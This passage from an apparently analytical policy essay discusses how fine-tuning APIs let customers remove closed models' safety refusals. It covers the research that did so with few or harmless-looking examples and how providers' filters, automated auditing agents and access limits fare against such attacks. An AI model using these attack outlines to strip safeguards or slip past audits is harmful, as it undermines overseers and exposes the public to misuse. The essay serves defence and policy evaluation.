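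In the United States, much of the argument in 2026 has been about Chinese models. In July, after the release of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, some officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using such models. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, put their names to a letter against US restrictions on open weights (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good (*Our position on open-weights models*, 2026). By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

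The fine-tuning experiments provide little evidence about these proposals, which depend on where a model comes from as well as whether its weights are public. A ban on use by American companies would also do little to prevent the misuse described in the hazard argument, since a criminal could ignore it.

The experiments are more relevant to the three bills on advanced AI compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. In principle, a regulator can evaluate a model whether or not its developer plans to release the weights. But to evaluate a closed model with a fine-tuning API realistically, evaluators would have to fine-tune it first, as a hostile customer would. Testing only the original GPT-4 would not have shown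 how readily the model complied after Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned it.

### Control that providers have and control that they use

The risk management papers of 2026 mostly accept that fine-tuning APIs make closed models more like open ones, but they still distinguish the two on other grounds. Casper and colleagues, including Henderson and Bommasani, give the familiar reasons why open-weight models are hard to manage: they can be modified, used without supervision and spread irreversibly. Only modification has a close counterpart in a fine-tuning API. Casper and colleagues omit monitoring of fine-tuning APIs from their list of open problems because it has no distinct application to open-weight models. In effect, they treat the API as a weakness of closed models that closed providers can address in their own ways.

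They also mention a difference in responsibility for harm that the five properties don't quite cover. Open-weight models often pass between many people in several countries, each of whom changes the model a little. When one of these versions causes harm, it can be hard to say who is responsible. With a model fine-tuned through an API, there is at least a customer who supplied the data and a company that ran the training.

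Tse and colleagues argue that far fewer people can threaten a closed model than an open one, but admit that fine-tuning APIs make this contrast "less clean in practice". They still recommend that assessors judge a closed model as its provider means it to run, with refusals and monitoring in place, and an open-weight model by the worst that a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning. This division is sensible when nobody outside the company can fine-tune the closed model, but the test for closed models is too lenient when the provider sells fine-tuning, because customers can produce versions that the provider never intended. Assessors should then also test the worst of those versions, along with the controls the provider actually applies to them.

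Their framework also ties the strictness of the checks to how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive evaluation, and one well below it needs much less. This applies the idea of marginal risk and has the same difficulty, because the extra risk depends on how well closed providers police their customers. An open model that is a few months behind adds little for a person who could fine-tune the best closed model unnoticed, but it may add a lot for someone the closed provider would catch.

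Defenders of open weights have a good reply: control protects nobody if the provider doesn't use it. A provider that never looks at its customers' training data knows no more about what they are doing than Meta knows about what people do with Llama 2. Kapoor and colleagues say only that closed developers can restrict or block access "in theory", and they warn against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer. They want analysts to examine how well existing defences work, and cite the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment as evidence that API safeguards can fail. Tse and colleagues also note that giving closed models more leeway assumes effective governance inside the company.

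A provider's control over fine-tuning has some value even when unused, because the provider can start using it later. After a serious incident, it could begin screening data, restrict fine-tuning to vetted customers, or shut the service down. The provider would first have to find out about the problem, and none of these steps would undo the harm. But OpenAI could decide in 2026 to wind down its fine-tuning service, while Meta has no comparable way to stop people fine-tuning the copies of Llama 2 they already have.

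## What providers of closed models have done about fine-tuning

The provider of a closed model has several ways to try to stop customers from training away the model's safeguards, though their effectiveness depends on how well the provider uses them. It can check a customer's examples before training, test the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it, and then filter or monitor requests and answers. It can also limit which customers may fine-tune which models, or end its fine-tuning service altogether.

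### Checking the data and the finished model

Zhan and colleagues told OpenAI that they had removed most of GPT-4's refusals, and OpenAI added some protections in response. When the researchers ran their method again, they found that OpenAI was filtering some harmful prompts, which made the method harder to use. Their training examples still got through, even though those examples contained plainly harmful answers.

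Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, later described a more thorough system in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Before training, the system scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the training job fails if any of these exceeds a set severity. After training, an automated test holds a simulated conversation with the new model and measures how often the model produces the same kinds of content. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

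Testing the finished model matters because a scan of the data cannot detect every problem. Qi and colleagues had shown that entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, and no filter for harmful content would flag such examples. But the four categories leave out malware and fraud, which were among the worst affected areas in the 2023 experiments. Microsoft also does not say how many harmful fine-tuning jobs its checks stop.

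Requiring a minimum amount of data does not help much either. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples but advises that so few will not noticeably influence the model's responses. That is sensible advice for teaching a model a new task, but in 2023 ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

These checks can reduce customers' privacy, as Henderson and colleagues had warned. Microsoft tries to limit this by running the evaluations in private workspaces and recording only whether the model is deployable. But that may leave investigators with little to examine after a series of suspicious failures.

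Stricter filters also hinder legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked for help on Microsoft's support forum after the data check blocked a job because of violent content. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and needed the flagged examples. It already had Microsoft's permission to change the filters on deployed models, but that permission did not cover the check on training data.

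Anthropic's own demonstration of fine-tuning was a project of the same type. Its *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) reports that training a small model to recognise insults, threats and explicit material in forum comments raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. A model can hardly learn to recognise threats without seeing some. The project differs from an attack in its target answers, which teach the model to label threats rather than write them, so a filter that only looks for violent content will confuse the two.

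### A trial of automated auditors

An auditor that can read the training data and query the model should detect harmful fine-tuning better than a fixed filter. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, as the auditor. It could read and summarise the training data, query the model before and after fine-tuning, run small programs, and try the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues had compiled. It then gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

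The researchers tested the auditor on 13 models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight were trained using attacks from earlier research, chosen because each training example looked harmless on its own and the attacks got past basic content moderation. The other five were trained on harmless data, including awkward cases such as Kashmiri, a language with little available text. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools, for more than 1,400 audits across the study.

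With all its tools, the auditor detected 56.2% of the attacks (90 of 160 audits of corrupted models) at a false-alarm rate of 1% (one of 100 audits of harmless models). Reading the training data alone detected 23.1% at the same false-alarm rate, and running only the standard set of harmful instructions detected 19.4%. The tools worked better together because some of the corrupted models behaved safely until the auditor used what it had learned from the data to choose its questions.

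Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs in a month, 20 of them hostile. At these rates, the auditor would flag about 11 hostile jobs and 100 legitimate ones, and miss the other nine hostile jobs. Roughly nine out of ten flagged customers would be innocent, so automatically closing their accounts would be a bad idea. But the auditor would still help a human team decide which jobs to review, because checking 111 jobs is far easier than checking 10,000.

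The study is too small to give firm estimates of these rates. The 1% rests on a single false alarm, and the researchers set the alarm threshold using the same audits they used to measure performance. When they allowed no false alarms, detection with the full set of tools fell to 6.2%. A more elaborate system, in which one auditor reviewed the findings of ten others, reached 49.4% detection with no false alarms. Some of the false alarms were arguably correct, because harmless training had slightly weakened the model's safeguards.

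The choice of attacks could bias the result in either direction. All eight were difficult to detect, and a provider would presumably catch a larger share of crude attacks. But an attacker who studied the auditor might find ways around it, although the researchers' own attempts to distract it failed. The study did not cover monitoring after deployment, which would give a provider another chance to notice misuse.

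### Monitoring use and limiting access

Once a customer starts using a model, the provider can look for abuse in the requests and answers, but the customer is often a company with thousands of users of its own. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, on 11 November 2026 Google began letting such companies label requests to its Gemini models with an anonymous identifier for each user. Google can then trace violations to one user and may not need to act against the company's entire project. But the label helps only after Google has recognised a violation, and only if the company supplies accurate identifiers.

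Providers can also limit which customers can fine-tune their models. Anthropic introduced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku in July 2024 through Bedrock, the AI service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and customers initially had to ask AWS for access. On 1 November, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability. Anthropic had said that its fine-tuning technique preserved the model family's low risk of harmful outputs, but published no safety results with the announcement. In February 2025, FAR.AI researchers reported that the models Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune were still vulnerable.

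Perhaps the most effective limit has been on which models customers may fine-tune, since a corrupted copy of a weak model can do less damage than a corrupted copy of a strong one. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight AI companies in late 2025, Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an old, small model. OpenAI offered it for the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, but not for GPT-5, its leading model at the time. Google was more permissive, offering it for models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which represented the company in the comparison.

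The institute found that seven of the eight companies had released the weights of at least one model, and that none of those models had safeguards designed to resist tampering. The closed providers had at least kept customers from fine-tuning some of their best models. Their reasons may have been commercial or technical, but the restriction gives the same protection either way.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning

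OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform in stages, which OpenAI sets out in its list of discontinued features:

- On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run fine-tuning before.
- On 2 July 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else.

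Fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the models on which they are based. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in early January that year can use the result for less than two weeks, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

OpenAI gave no reason for the withdrawal in its notice. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI pointed to its newest models in an email to developers, and Tessl's own explanation is that such models reduce the need for fine-tuning. One customer guessed in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that OpenAI wanted to save money. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that OpenAI found serious misuse or came to regard fine-tuning as too dangerous.

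It does show what a closed provider can do. Meta has no such power over Llama 2, and a cloud company that stops hosting an open-weight model cuts off access only to its own hosted version. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* records that Amazon withdrew its hosted version of Llama 3.1 405B, a later and larger Meta model, on 7 July 2026. Requests to Amazon's version now fail, but anyone who saved the weights can still run and fine-tune them.

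The withdrawal is less informative about how quickly a provider would respond to danger. OpenAI allowed eight months between closing the platform to new customers and closing it to active ones, and left existing fine-tuned models running in the meantime. If someone corrupted a model in 2025 and nobody noticed, it could remain usable until January 2027. OpenAI could presumably move faster in an emergency, since its general policy on retiring models allows shorter notice when safety requires it.

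The withdrawal also covers only OpenAI's own platform. In May 2026, Microsoft still listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other OpenAI models as available for fine-tuning on its separate service. OpenAI's notice concerns self-service fine-tuning, so it does not rule out private arrangements with selected customers.

### Closed models that customers can still fine-tune

Google, unlike OpenAI, is expanding access to fine-tuning. Google Cloud made fine-tuning generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Microsoft offers a form of fine-tuning for GPT-5, but by invitation only. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies tasks and an automatic grader, and training makes answers that the grader scores highly more likely. In the 2023 experiments, the customer instead supplied answers for the model to imitate.

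Claude 3 Haiku is no longer available for fine-tuning. AWS does not allow new fine-tuning jobs on a model it has marked for retirement, and it marked Claude 3 Haiku in its main regions on 10 March 2026. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, the model itself stopped working in most regions on 10 September and in the last region on 27 November. Unless Anthropic has opened another model to fine-tuning since late 2025, customers can no longer fine-tune any Claude model.

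| Closed model | Service | Access to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud | Generally available since 20 November 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite | Google Cloud | Generally available since 19 October 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Microsoft | By invitation, as of June 2026 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Microsoft | Generally available, as of May 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
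| Claude 3 Haiku | AWS | None |

None of these is among the newest closed models. OpenAI will retire GPT-5 from its own API on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. Google released several Gemini 4 models in October and November 2026, and its announcements do not mention fine-tuning. Google may add it later, as it did for Gemini 3.8 Flash some time after customers had started using that model.

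The older OpenAI models probably offer a criminal little that open-weight models do not. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. If so, the best open-weight models of July 2026 roughly matched the closed models of December 2025 to March 2026. The version of GPT-5 that Microsoft lets customers fine-tune dates from August 2025, and GPT-4.1 is older. In 2023, however, GPT-4 offered a criminal much that open-weight models did not.

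It is less clear how Gemini 3.8 Flash compares with the best open-weight models. Google still uses it as the default in CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs security flaws in software, even though the tool also supports Gemini 4. This suggests that the model is reasonably good at security work, where misuse could be serious. If it is better at this work than the best open-weight models, Google's checks on fine-tuning protect a capability that criminals could not get by downloading a model.

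### Evidence of actual misuse

The experiments on fine-tuning APIs show that attacks are possible, but not how often criminals have tried them. Zhan and colleagues attacked GPT-4 by arrangement with OpenAI, and Egler and colleagues took their eight attacks from research papers. Even if a provider detected all of those attacks in testing, we would not know how many hostile customers it has.

A criminal has some reason to avoid these services. Fine-tuning a closed model means opening an account, paying, and sending the training data to a company that could report it. This is mainly worth doing when the closed model is clearly better than the altered open-weight models already in circulation, or when the criminal cannot run a large model on their own equipment.

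A lack of public cases would be weak evidence of safety. Someone who receives a fraudulent email usually cannot tell which model wrote it, let alone whether that model was fine-tuned. The provider has the training data and can log requests, but it may not recognise misuse or may not publish what it finds. Providers could make safety easier to judge by reporting how many fine-tuning jobs they block, how many of those blocks are mistakes, and how many fine-tuned models they later shut down for abuse.
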